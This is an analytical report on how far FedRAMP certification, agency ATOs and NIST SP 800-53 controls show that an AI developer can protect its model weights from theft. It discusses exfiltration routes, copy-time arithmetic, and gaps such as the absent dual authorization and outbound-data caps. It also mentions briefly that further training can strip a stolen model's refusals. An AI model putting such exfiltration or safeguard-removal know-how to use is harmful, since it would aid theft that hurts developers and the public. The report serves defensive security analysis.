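# FedRAMP, NIST SP 800-53 and defense impact levels as evidence that AI developers protect their model weights

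## Model weights, federal accreditation and the question between them

An AI company that sells a cloud service to a US federal agency usually has to show that the service meets a government security scheme. An official finding that it does is called an accreditation. The main scheme for cloud services is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews a service so that many agencies can rely on one assessment. The Department of Defense adds its own grades. People outside government sometimes take an accreditation as a sign that the whole company is secure, and in particular that it can protect its model weights from theft. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

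### The weights and their copies

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The largest models' weights fill terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary. The weights incorporate nearly everything a developer spends money on to make a model, including data, computing time and improvements in method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words, by RAND's estimate. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

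Stealing the weights therefore lets someone skip the costly part of developing a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the loss to the developer's business and to its country, since a foreign rival could make up "potentially years" of technological advantage. A thief could also misuse the model. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but that training sits largely in the weights, where a thief can undo it. According to *AI Security Priorities*, research has shown that further training on relatively few examples is enough to remove such safeguards while leaving the model's capabilities intact. Filters that a developer runs around the model on its own servers are even less of an obstacle, because the thief doesn't have to install them.

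The size of the head start is less clear than the talk of years implies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the best models with freely downloadable weights. On that estimate, a stolen copy would lose much of its competitive value fairly quickly, though the thief would have the most capable model available in the meantime. The estimate compares published models, so it leaves out any that developers have trained but not yet released.

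A theft also can't be reversed. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but stolen weights keep working, and the developer can't check whether a thief has deleted them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when developers publish a model deliberately, hosting sites can later take the files down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already stored a copy keeps it. According to the report, stolen weights are expected to pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations that accompany a deliberate release.

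RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. The two claims are consistent if a leak does not have to be a theft. Neither offers much reassurance about covert state operations, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

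The weights of a single model exist in many places at once. RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect them:

- training, where the weights come into being;
- research, where staff adapt or study the trained model;
- internal deployment, where the company uses its own model;
- public service through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which customers' software sends requests to the model;
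- on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model on its own.

Some of these environments are harder to guard than others. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that serve them, contrasts the purpose-built and fairly uniform clusters used for training with the rented chips, shared data centers and scattered locations needed to serve customers. A served copy also stays unchanged across millions of requests, which gives an attacker time. Research adds a different problem, which is the people who work with the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, lists training, serving, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings as jobs that need direct access to the weights. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization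 FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to scale this back.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including finding an additional, less secure copy. It warns that such a copy defeats otherwise comprehensive security. RAND's experts disagreed on how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

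### From an agency's duty to a reusable certification

The federal scheme has a different purpose, which is to protect the government's own information. Under section 3554 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, the head of each agency must provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that unauthorized access, disclosure or disruption would cause. This duty comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 law with the same abbreviation.

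To decide how much protection a system needs, an agency first rates it under FIPS 199, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rating is Low, Moderate or High impact, depending on how badly a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt the agency's operations, its assets or individual people. High means the harm could be severe or catastrophic.

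The category determines the baseline, a set of controls that NIST has selected from its catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. A control is a safeguard or procedure, and the catalogue groups controls into families such as access control, personnel security, physical protection and supply chain risk management. Agencies can adjust the selection. After the controls are tested, a senior agency official reviews the remaining risk and, if it seems acceptable, signs an authorization to operate (ATO), the agency's formal decision to accept the risk of using that particular system.

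All this was designed for systems that agencies control. But a commercial cloud provider owns the machines and employs the staff, and dozens of agencies may want the same service. Without coordination, each agency would have to assess the provider separately. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agencies' management, created FedRAMP in December 2011 to avoid this repetition. A provider goes through one assessment, and each agency draws on the results for its own ATO.

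FedRAMP operated under that OMB memorandum for eleven years. In 2022 Congress gave it a basis in statute with the FedRAMP Authorization Act and placed it in the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency. OMB's director then replaced the 2011 memorandum with M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024). Young counted over 300 cloud offerings whose authorizations agencies had reused hundreds of times, and she wanted a marketplace of many thousands. The early program had concentrated on rented computing infrastructure, but agencies now wanted finished applications delivered over the internet, including AI assistants opened in a browser.

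Young also defined FedRAMP's scope as cloud products that create, collect, process, store or maintain federal information on an agency's behalf. Its exclusions include search engines, and services that supply commercially available information without collecting any from the government. Whether a service falls under FedRAMP therefore depends on the government information it handles, not on the value of the provider's own property.

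FedRAMP's latest overhaul, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, was released in late June 2026 and took effect on July 4. The rules will bind everyone from January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's announcement, *Propelling Change* (2026). There are now two types of certification. The older type, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans, while its intended successor, 20x, relies mainly on measured outcomes. FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027, but existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

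The rules also changed the program's terminology. Most writing about AI companies and FedRAMP predates the change, so both the old and new terms are still in use.

| Older name | Name since 2026 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | FedRAMP certification | Finding that a cloud service has completed FedRAMP's review |
| FedRAMP Ready | Class A | Entry grade, which can draw on security reports written for other purposes |
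| Low | Class B | Grade for initial production use |
| Moderate | Class C | Grade with deeper assessment and more detail for agencies |
| High | Class D | Grade with the deepest assessment |
| Authorization boundary | Assessment scope | The people, equipment, software and data flows under assessment |
| Third-party assessment organization (3PAO) | Independent assessor | Firm that FedRAMP recognizes to test a provider's claims |
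| System security plan | Certification package overview and security decision record | The provider's account of its security decisions |
| Continuous monitoring | Ongoing certification | What a provider must keep doing to stay certified |

The old term "continuous monitoring" still refers to the duty that agencies themselves keep, and informally to the scans and reports required of providers.

FedRAMP attributes much of the renaming to misunderstanding. In *What's Changing in 2026*, its staff complain that far too many people, inside and outside government, took a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk across the whole federal government. The new term separates FedRAMP's finding from the agency's ATO. The classes can also be misread. FedRAMP's page of marketplace designations explains that a class shows the depth of information in a certification package, not the "security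 level" of the product. Yet *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the classes as "the level of security to be provided by the cloud service". If specialist lawyers read the classes that way, customers and journalists presumably will too.

### What the accreditation protects, and what the thief wants

People who work on weight security use a different scale. RAND's five security levels, drawn up after interviews with 32 experts, rank a system by the most capable attacker it could probably withstand. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts. A system at SL3 could likely stop cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the top cyber-capable nations can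 mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority; Thiergart and colleagues picture the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible", and the task force behind the draft standard hopes to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. RAND's experts largely agreed about what the two lowest levels require but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

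A FIPS 199 category is a judgment about how much harm an agency would suffer if its system failed, while a RAND level concerns who could break in. There is no conversion table between Class D and SL4, though both may sound like "high security".

The inference from accreditation to weight security does have some basis, though. RAND listed compliance with FedRAMP High, now Class D, as one of about forty entries in its benchmark for SL4, along with hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the weight storage and four independent layers of security. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, meaning a set of additions to the existing catalogue, and expect most controls from today's high-security baselines to remain necessary. Both the benchmark and the draft include federal requirements, but this doesn't establish how much of the protection those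 requirements provide.

Federal accreditation and weight security are meant to protect different things. An accreditation concerns the government's data in a particular product. FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data as the electronic material that agencies and the people they authorize put into a cloud service to be stored or processed. Model weights are put there by the developer and belong to it. Weight security concerns every copy of the weights, including those in places that no government customer uses.

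If a thief copies a model from a research cluster that holds no federal data, the developer has lost its model but the agencies have lost nothing. An intruder who gets into an agency employee's account and reads the documents uploaded to an AI assistant causes the kind of breach that the federal scheme is meant to prevent, without obtaining the weights. Most cases will be less clear-cut. A machine needs the weights in memory to answer an agency's question, so a locked door or an access log around that machine may well protect both the weights and the agency's data.

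When someone learns that a developer's product has a FedRAMP certification or a defense accreditation, how much more confident should they become that the developer could stop a given class of attacker from taking its model weights from any place it keeps them?

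## What an authorization to operate asserts and what it leaves out

An ATO covers an agency's system. If a department uses an AI developer's assistant to summarize case files, the department authorizes its own case-file system, and the assistant is an outside service that the system relies on. FedRAMP warns agencies in its current guidance, "Do not simply ATO a cloud service offering itself!" Strictly speaking, the agency holds the ATO and the developer holds at most a certification, so saying that a developer "has an ATO" confuses two decisions that different people make.

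### The steps and who answers for them

The developer first compiles a certification package. Under the 2026 rules, FedRAMP (2026) expects the package to contain an overview of the service, an explanation of how the developer has addressed each applicable rule and control, and a real or sample copy of the quarterly report that agencies will later receive. The developer must have checked the contents within the previous seven days and is accountable for their accuracy and completeness, including any part that a consultant or assessor wrote. Assessors used to submit applications for their clients, but FedRAMP stopped this because it left people unsure who was responsible for the information.

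For Classes B, C and D, an independent assessor must have finished testing the service within the three months before the application. If the assessment is older, the assessor can review what has changed since, up to nine months. Class A requires no such assessment, and a developer can instead supply a recent SOC 2 Type II report, a commercial audit of how a company's controls worked over a period of time.

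How closely FedRAMP reviews the result depends on whether an agency has already assessed and authorized the service. If one has, FedRAMP mostly checks that the package is complete. In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP described its Rev5 review as a point-in-time assessment "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". If no agency has, FedRAMP assesses the service itself and its director signs the authorization. The director is responsible for deciding how much risk is compatible with the FedRAMP label. Young allows but doesn't require "red team" exercises, in which specialists attack the service as an adversary would.

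Only the agency can decide whether to approve a service for a particular use. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* tells agencies to begin by identifying what work the service will support, what federal information it will handle and which uses to prohibit. The agency rates its system under FIPS 199, selects controls and compares certified services. It then configures the chosen service and tests the parts it is responsible for, such as whether staff can log in only through the agency's accounts and whether the right logs reach its security team. The agency's authorizing official reads an account of the remaining risk and signs a letter that identifies the approved use, the information involved, the required settings and any conditions. The agency sends FedRAMP a copy.

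The official weighs risk to the agency. Theft of the developer's weights could matter to that decision, because a thief might study the stolen copy for ways to manipulate the assistant the agency uses. But none of these steps requires the official to consider theft, and the official has no authority to accept the harm it could do to the developer or the public.

### The presumption of adequacy

The FedRAMP Authorization Act limits how much of this work an agency can redo. According to Young, an agency must presume that the security assessment in a certified service's package is adequate for issuing an ATO at or below the package's FIPS 199 impact level. The presumption lasts as long as the provider meets its ongoing duties. It applies to the evidence, so the official can accept the assessment as sound and still find the risk too high for a particular use.

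An agency can overcome the presumption by showing a "demonstrable need" for security requirements that go beyond the package, such as a law that applies to its particular data, or by finding the package "wholly or substantially deficient" for the purpose of an authorization. Under the rules for agencies that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, an agency may ask a provider to clarify its package, but it must not demand further information or materials unless the agency's head, or a delegate, determines that there is a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. An agency also needs such a determination to insist on Rev5 over 20x, or the reverse.

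These limits keep the assessment reusable, but they also make it harder to find out how a developer protects its model weights. The standard package doesn't cover how the developer guards the weights on its research cluster, so an official who wanted that information would have to persuade the head of the agency that the agency needs it. An agency that relies on the model for sensitive work might be able to justify the request.

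The presumption also means that ten ATOs are not ten independent checks of the developer. Each agency has presumably tested its own configuration, but all ten officials had the same package covering the provider's side, and some may not have read it. In its January proposal, FedRAMP complained that agency security officials sometimes adopted an "authorized" service without reviewing the materials because they mistakenly believed that FedRAMP or other agencies were overseeing its security for them.

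### Two paths to certification

There are two paths by which a service can become certified. On the agency path, an agency authorizes the service first and then sponsors it for certification. On the program path, the provider applies directly to FedRAMP. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path*, the agency path is available only for Rev5 and the program path mostly for 20x. The combinations now look like this:

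| Type and path | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20x, program | Open since August 3, 2026 | Open since August 31, 2026 | Open since August 31, 2026 | Pilot planned |
| Rev5, program | Listed in the May 2026 preview of the rules | Limited cases | Limited cases | No |
| Rev5, agency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The opening dates come from a July update by FedRAMP (2026). The limited Rev5 cases are temporary arrangements for services that lost their sponsoring agency or held the old "FedRAMP Ready" status.

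For now, a provider that wants Class D needs an agency willing to be the first to authorize its service. The rules for that path still refer to an ATO "for the cloud service offering", which is hard to reconcile with FedRAMP's advice never to authorize an offering by itself. A program certification, by contrast, can exist before any agency official has accepted risk. A certified service can also end up with no ATO if it loses its last agency customer, since an agency that stops using a service rescinds its ATO.

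In the May 2026 preview of its new rules, FedRAMP stated that it grants no authorization to operate "of any kind" and accepts no risk on behalf of agencies or the government as a whole. It makes no contract with the provider, and it described its enforcement authority as minimal beyond requesting "Corrective Action" from anyone who isn't following the process. FedRAMP's current guidance page, *Federal Agencies*, states that the program "is not an oversight or enforcement body". OMB, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office do have oversight powers, but the page describes them as auditing agency officials, not cloud providers.

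FedRAMP has some leverage over providers, because it warns that those that fail in their ongoing duties will lose their certification. Young also allows FedRAMP, with its board's approval, to open a special review that can recommend changes a provider must make to stay certified. A company with large federal sales would take either threat seriously. But both relate to the certified service, so they give FedRAMP little influence over what a developer does with its weights elsewhere.

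### What a class measures

FedRAMP described its grades in three ways during the first half of 2026. In January, it proposed numbered levels instead of letters and stressed that these levels "do not indicate the security of the cloud service overall". In its May preview, it went further, calling the classes "unrelated to the overall security of a cloud service offering" and adding that certification does not determine how secure a provider is. In the final rules of June 24, it defined a class as the "category of assurance" that a service supplies to government customers, from minimal at Class A to significant at Class D.

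The final definition and the final step-by-step guidance for agencies both drop the word "unrelated", so the May sentence is best cited as a preview, not a current rule. FedRAMP did keep a milder version of the idea. Its guidance ties the classes to how much assurance information the provider has committed to supplying, and tells agencies not to treat them as one-for-one replacements for Low, Moderate and High. Young, however, ties the presumption of adequacy to impact levels that FedRAMP no longer assigns to services.

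Assurance means grounds for believing a claim. A thorough survey of a house gives a buyer more assurance than a quick look, whether or not the house is sound. The 20x rules, for example, use Key Security Indicators (KSIs), short statements of a security outcome that a provider must show. For each indicator, FedRAMP recommends at least one automated check at Class B, requires two at Class C and will require four at Class D. The extra checks make a failure more likely to be noticed, but they don't change the outcome the provider is aiming for.

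Still, "unrelated" was too strong, because Rev5 sets a minimum list of controls for each class. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rules, describes expectations that increase with each class. A provider that has to document and test more safeguards will usually end up with more of them. The final definition seems to me the better guide if "assurance" is read narrowly. A higher class then means more evidence about the service and probably somewhat better security, though better security isn't guaranteed.

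Two services in the same FedRAMP class may apply different thresholds, because FedRAMP has removed most of the specific values it used to fix within the Rev5 controls and now leaves providers to set their own. The same class letter will also mean different things under the Rev5 and 20x certifications, which further complicates comparisons. FedRAMP staff expect the 20x version of Class D to provide more assurance than the Rev5 version, according to *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, the plan for the Class D pilot. The plan admits at most ten providers, with applications in early December 2026 and final packages due in March 2027.

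### Signing with known weaknesses

An official can sign an ATO while knowing that the system has flaws. The traditional way to handle them is a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which lists each weakness with an intended fix and a date. The plan is meant to make flaws temporary, but FedRAMP eliminated providers' POA&Ms in its 2026 rules, commenting that they "were mostly used to accept weakness for an extended period of time anyway".

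Under FedRAMP's new vulnerability rules, a list of accepted vulnerabilities replaces plans of action and milestones (POA&Ms). A vulnerability counts as accepted if the provider doesn't intend to fix or fully mitigate it, or won't have done so within the longest overdue period the rules allow. FedRAMP defines vulnerabilities broadly, to include missing controls, weak passwords and misconfigured machines as well as software bugs. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that providers must include the accepted ones in their quarterly reports. According to Crowell & Moring, providers must adopt the new rules by December 7, 2026, so older packages may still contain POA&Ms. Agencies keep their own POA&Ms, but only for problems they are responsible for managing or accepting.

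Providers disclose weaknesses more openly in the new list than they did in the old plans, and the list also makes the order of decisions clearer. The provider decides to accept a weakness, and each agency then decides whether it can accept the provider's decision. An agency with concerns can attach conditions to its ATO. The department in the earlier example might limit the assistant to public documents or switch off a feature that connects it to other systems. It might also rely on a compensating control, a different safeguard that covers the same gap. If a later report worries the official enough that the ATO is likely to be withdrawn, the agency must tell FedRAMP.

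Accepting risk in this way can be reasonable, because the alternative to a flawed cloud service may be an older in-house system with worse flaws. Young also regards the move to commercial services as a security benefit in itself. But she lets FedRAMP accept a given level of risk for reasons such as "reduced burden on providers". An outsider who sees only the signature can't tell whether the official accepted a trivial risk or accepted a serious one for a reason like that.

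Under FedRAMP, providers rate a weakness by its "potential agency impact", the estimated effect on all the agencies that use the service. This rating may understate the risk to model weights. Suppose a flaw would let an engineer copy the model from a production server without exposing any agency's documents or interrupting the service. The developer could lose its most valuable asset, yet the flaw's impact on agencies might well be rated low. A sensible developer would fix the flaw anyway, but the federal rating would add little pressure to do so.

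### Inferences from an ATO to the developer

If an agency has issued an ATO for a system that uses a developer's certified service, an outsider can reasonably infer the following:

- A senior official judged the remaining risk to the agency acceptable for a stated use, because that is the decision the signature records.
- The developer has put its security decisions for the service on record and is accountable for their accuracy, because the certification rules require both. At Class B or above, an independent assessor has also tested the service.
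- The developer can sustain a fairly demanding compliance operation, especially at Class D, which FedRAMP's preview described as requiring "an immense investment". This is modest evidence about the rest of the company, since some of the same staff and tools may protect other systems.

The ATO does not support these inferences:

- The service has no serious known weaknesses. Officials can sign with conditions, open plans or accepted risks, and the letter's existence doesn't reveal which.
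- Someone in government has judged the weights safe from theft. The official weighs harm to the agency, and the standard steps don't ask about the developer's own losses.
- The developer's training and research systems meet the same standard. The decision concerns an agency system and the service it uses, and copies of the weights outside the assessed scope may have had no federal review at all.
- A Class D service can withstand a more capable attacker than a Class C service. The classes grade assurance and commitments to customers, and they name no attacker.
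- A developer with many agency customers has passed many examinations. The presumption of adequacy exists so that agencies can reuse one.
- A developer without an ATO has poor security. It may never have sought federal customers, or it may hold a program certification that no agency has used yet.

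## How NIST SP 800-53 controls apply to the theft of weights

For a Rev5 certification, an independent assessor tests a service against a list of controls from NIST SP 800-53. (The 20x type uses Key Security Indicators instead.) Some of the NIST controls would hinder a thief who wanted the model weights, but how much depends on how the controls are worded and on details that the provider fills in.

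### How a control works

A control starts with a statement of what an organization must do. Under AU-6, for example, the organization must review its audit records (logs of who did what on a system), look for unusual activity, and report it. NIST's text, which FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* reproduces, lets the organization decide how often to review the logs, what activity counts as unusual, and whom to tell. NIST calls these settings parameters. Many controls also have enhancements, which add requirements and are numbered in parentheses. AU-6(5) requires the organization to analyze its logs together with other information, such as vulnerability scans or performance data.

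Once an organization sets a control's parameter, the value becomes a permanent part of that control, according to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*. One provider might review its logs every hour and another every month, and both could satisfy AU-6 if their reviewers accept the interval.

FedRAMP used to narrow these differences by setting most of the values itself. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains why it stopped. The old values came largely from standards that the defense and homeland security departments had agreed on before those departments used commercial clouds. Providers also promised no more than the values required. If FedRAMP asked for something every 30 days, they promised it every 30 days, even when their commercial service did it daily. FedRAMP expects the change to produce safer systems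 and more accurate paperwork.

That may be right for a developer that already guards its weights carefully, because its record will now describe what it does. But a careless developer no longer has a fixed minimum to meet. Its record can contain a value that is too weak unless a reader notices, and the readers are mainly interested in the government's data.

The few remaining values reflect the same interest. For SA-9(5), which restricts where a provider may process and store information, FedRAMP specifies "all federal customer data". For IA-4(4), it requires account identifiers that mark contractors and foreign nationals. This could help a developer know who can reach its weights, but none of the values mentions weights.

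### How the baseline is chosen

An agency rates each system for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest of the three ratings, which NIST calls the high water mark, decides the baseline. A system is High if a leak of its case files would be catastrophic, even if an outage would do little harm.

The ratings measure harm, which NIST defines to include damage to "other organizations, or the Nation". The theft of a leading AI model could plausibly cause such damage, but the agency rates the information it is responsible for, and the weights belong to the developer. The agency would normally give the same rating to two assistants that summarize the same case files, even if one used a small model that anyone can download and the other used the most capable model in the world.

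The developer chooses which certification class to apply for, presumably with its customers' needs in mind. FedRAMP's 2026 rules list 155 controls for Class B, 322 for Class C and 409 for Class D, counting each enhancement separately.

Not all of the 87 controls that separate Class D from Class C are relevant to theft. Twelve are contingency planning controls, which protect availability by using backups and alternate sites to keep a service running after a disaster. They could make theft easier if the provider backs up its weights, because each backup is another copy to guard. However, FedRAMP requires encryption of backups in both classes, under CP-9(8).

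NIST intends a baseline as a starting point that organizations then adapt, a process it calls tailoring. An organization can:

- drop controls that don't apply, such as rules for wireless networks in a system that has none;
- use a compensating control where the original is impractical;
- set the parameters;
- add controls from the rest of the catalogue to deal with a particular threat.

An organization must record its reasons for removing any control. NIST gives the example of a small organization that can't divide sensitive duties among several people and relies on more frequent audits or stricter screening instead. An AI developer with a small research team could make a similar argument.

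Adding controls is the part of tailoring that matters most for weights. A developer could start with the Class D list and add the controls it needs to protect its models. Communities with a shared problem can also agree on an overlay, like the SL5 draft. FedRAMP's lists are minimums, so they allow these additions but don't require them.

### Following one theft

Suppose an intruder takes over the account of an engineer who maintains an AI service. With that account, the intruder reaches the storage that holds the weights, gets them in readable form and copies them to a machine outside the company, while the developer's security team tries to detect the theft. Suppose also that the storage is inside the assessment scope, so the federal controls apply to it.

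The table shows the most relevant controls at each step, along with controls for two variations, theft by an employee and theft through a supplier. "Required" means that FedRAMP includes the control in the minimum Rev5 list for that class.

| Step | Control | Required for |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the account | IA-2(1) and IA-2(2), multi-factor login | C and D |
| | AC-2(12), monitoring accounts for atypical use | C and D |
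| Reaching the storage | AC-6, least privilege | C and D |
| | AC-6(3), network access to privileged commands | D only |
| | AC-3(2), dual authorization | Neither |
| Decrypting the weights | SC-28 and SC-28(1), encryption at rest | C and D |
| | SC-12, management of encryption keys | C and D |
| Copying them out | SC-7(5), blocking traffic by default | C and D |
| | SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | D only |
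| | AC-20(2), restricting portable storage | C and D |
| Detecting the theft | SI-4(18), analysis for covert exfiltration | C and D |
| | SI-4(10), visibility of encrypted communications | D only |
| | SI-4(20), monitoring privileged users | D only |
| Theft by an employee | AT-2(2), training about insider threats | C and D |
| | IR-4(6), handling insider incidents | D only |
| | PM-12, insider threat program | Neither |
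| Theft through a supplier | SR-3, supply chain controls and processes | C and D |
| | SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | D only |

An attacker who stole an engineer's password would still need her second factor to log in. FedRAMP requires that factor to be phishing-resistant, so a fake login page shouldn't capture anything useful. Class C and Class D providers must also use a factor from a separate device. These requirements are a strong defense against stolen passwords, a common method of attack. They do less against an intruder who controls the engineer's laptop and waits for her to log in, because the intruder can then act as a properly authenticated user. The developer would have to notice unusual activity on the account.

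AC-6 requires least privilege, which means giving people only the access they need for their work. It doesn't settle how many people need access to the stored weights, a question on which RAND's experts disagreed. A developer that can explain why 300 engineers need access might satisfy AC-6 as well as one that has cut the number to 20. FedRAMP requires periodic reviews of privileges in both classes under AC-6(7), but the provider decides what access each job needs.

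Dual authorization would make a bigger difference. It requires two people to approve an action, so an intruder with one engineer's account would also have to compromise a second person. FedRAMP doesn't require dual authorization for either class. It requires both to have separation of duties (AC-5), which prevents one person from holding certain combinations of roles, but a single role may still be enough to read the weights.

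FedRAMP requires encryption at rest even for Class B. This encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk or gets at the storage without the keys. But the engineer's account may well have permission to use the keys, and then the storage system will decrypt the files for whoever controls the account. The machines that serve the model also need the weights in usable form.

SC-28 has another gap because the organization chooses which stored information the control covers, and FedRAMP doesn't specify what to include. A provider could name its customers' data and leave out the weights, though many would probably encrypt all of their storage anyway.

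SC-7 requires a provider to monitor and control communications at the outer edge of its system and at important points inside. Class C and Class D providers must also block any network traffic they have not specifically allowed. To send the weights out over the network, an intruder therefore has to find a permitted route, such as the connection that carries the model's answers to customers or the one that engineers use to move files. The restrictions on portable storage matter too, because an employee could carry the weights out on a portable drive.

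SC-7(10) addresses the copying of weights more directly than any other control, but Class C providers don't have to implement it. This is probably the most important difference between the two classes for weight security.

According to Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, SI-4(18) requires monitoring of outbound communications at points inside the system to detect covert exfiltration. FedRAMP added this control to its Moderate baseline, now Class C, when it adopted the fifth revision of SP 800-53. A Class D provider must also make encrypted traffic visible to its monitoring tools, because encryption could otherwise hide the weights, and must monitor privileged users more closely.

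The provider largely decides what its security team looks for. In the texts that FedRAMP reproduces, SI-4 has the provider define its monitoring objectives, and SI-4(5) has it define the signs of compromise that trigger an alert. A team that has set its alerts to detect the theft of customer records could miss the theft of model weights, which are very large files that contain no such records.

All three FedRAMP classes require insider threat training and staff screening. Class D also requires a capability for handling incidents that involve insiders. But no class includes PM-12, which calls for an organization-wide insider threat program, because FedRAMP includes no controls from the program management family. A developer can still run such a program, but its certification wouldn't show that it does.

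More controls cover the supply chain, 12 for Class C and 14 for Class D. SR-3 requires a provider to have a process for finding weaknesses in its supply chain and lets the provider choose the safeguards against them. FedRAMP also requires the provider to document the custody of devices before they enter the assessed system. Class D adds tamper protection, screening of developers (SA-21) and checks that software has a valid digital signature before installation (CM-14). These controls could stop a thief who plants a malicious component in the machines that run the model instead of using an engineer's account.

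A control that the table lists as required may not be fully working, because the provider may have accepted a weakness in it.

### How quickly the weights could leave

The size of the weights gives the defender some time, because a large file takes longer to copy. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Copying it at 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours.

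| Speed of copying | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

A thief could halve these times by storing each weight in 4 bits, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. Copying different parts of the file from ten machines at once would cut the times to a tenth, as long as each machine had its own limit and the thief had access to all ten.

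A slow theft is easier to interrupt than a fast one. Suppose the developer's security team reviews the logs once a week. A theft at 1 Gbit/s that starts at a random moment has only about a 1% chance of still being in progress when a review begins. Otherwise, the team will at best find evidence of a completed theft. At 10 Mbit/s, the copying takes more than a week, so at least one review will happen before it finishes. Under SI-4(2), Class C and Class D providers must also have automated tools that support near real-time analysis. With these tools, the developer could interrupt even the fast theft if the tools recognize it and someone responds within two hours.

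A cap on outgoing data would give the security team more time to respond to a theft. It need not disrupt the service, because text takes far less data than weights. If a word takes about six bytes, a machine limited to 10 Mbit/s could still send nearly 280 answers of 750 words every second. Images and video would need a higher cap. Engineers also sometimes have to move the weights, so the developer would need a separate, closely guarded route for those transfers.

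No control in the Class C or Class D list sets a cap on outgoing data. SC-7(10) requires providers to prevent exfiltration, but its only parameter is how often they test for it, according to ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10*, a reference page on the High baseline. FedRAMP's current guidance doesn't specify that frequency. A provider may meet the control with a strict cap or with software that looks for sensitive customer data in outgoing messages. Both could count as preventing exfiltration, but the software might not recognize model weights.

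Some tests also reveal more than others about how well weights are protected. A provider might try to send a few fake customer records out of the system and confirm that it blocks them. A better test for weight theft would be to try to send out a file of about a terabyte that contains no customer data, using an ordinary engineer's access. RAND's SL4 benchmark goes further than any of these federal requirements because it includes limits enforced by hardware, which an intruder who controls the software can't simply switch off.

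### The attacker that NIST assumed

The High baseline is for systems whose failure would do the most harm, but NIST's own list of assumptions suggests that NIST did not design it for the most capable attackers.

NIST assumes that systems are connected to networks, that several people use them and that the organization has the resources to implement the controls. It lists insider threats and advanced persistent threats (APTs) among the conditions that the baselines do not address. An APT is a skilled and well-funded attacker, often working for a state, that can pursue a target over a long period. Where these conditions apply, NIST advises that "additional controls" are likely needed for adequate protection, whether the baseline is Low, Moderate or High.

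A developer of leading AI models has to expect both kinds of attacker, so by NIST's reasoning even a complete High baseline is probably not enough.

The lists contain some controls against insiders and covert exfiltration, as the table shows. FedRAMP selects its own controls from the catalogue and in places goes beyond NIST's baselines, so a Class D provider may be somewhat better prepared than NIST's warning implies. But a few relevant controls don't amount to a defense against a state that can devote large teams to one target. For instance, the lists don't require dual authorization, which would matter a great deal if a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer.

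NIST has published a separate set of requirements for defending against attackers of this kind, SP 800-172. It supplements SP 800-171, the ordinary requirements for contractors' systems that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive government information that isn't classified. When NIST issued the first version of SP 800-172 in 2021, it explained that the ordinary requirements were "not designed to fully address high-end threats, such as the APT". That statement is about SP 800-171, not the High baseline, so the list of assumptions is better evidence about Class D.

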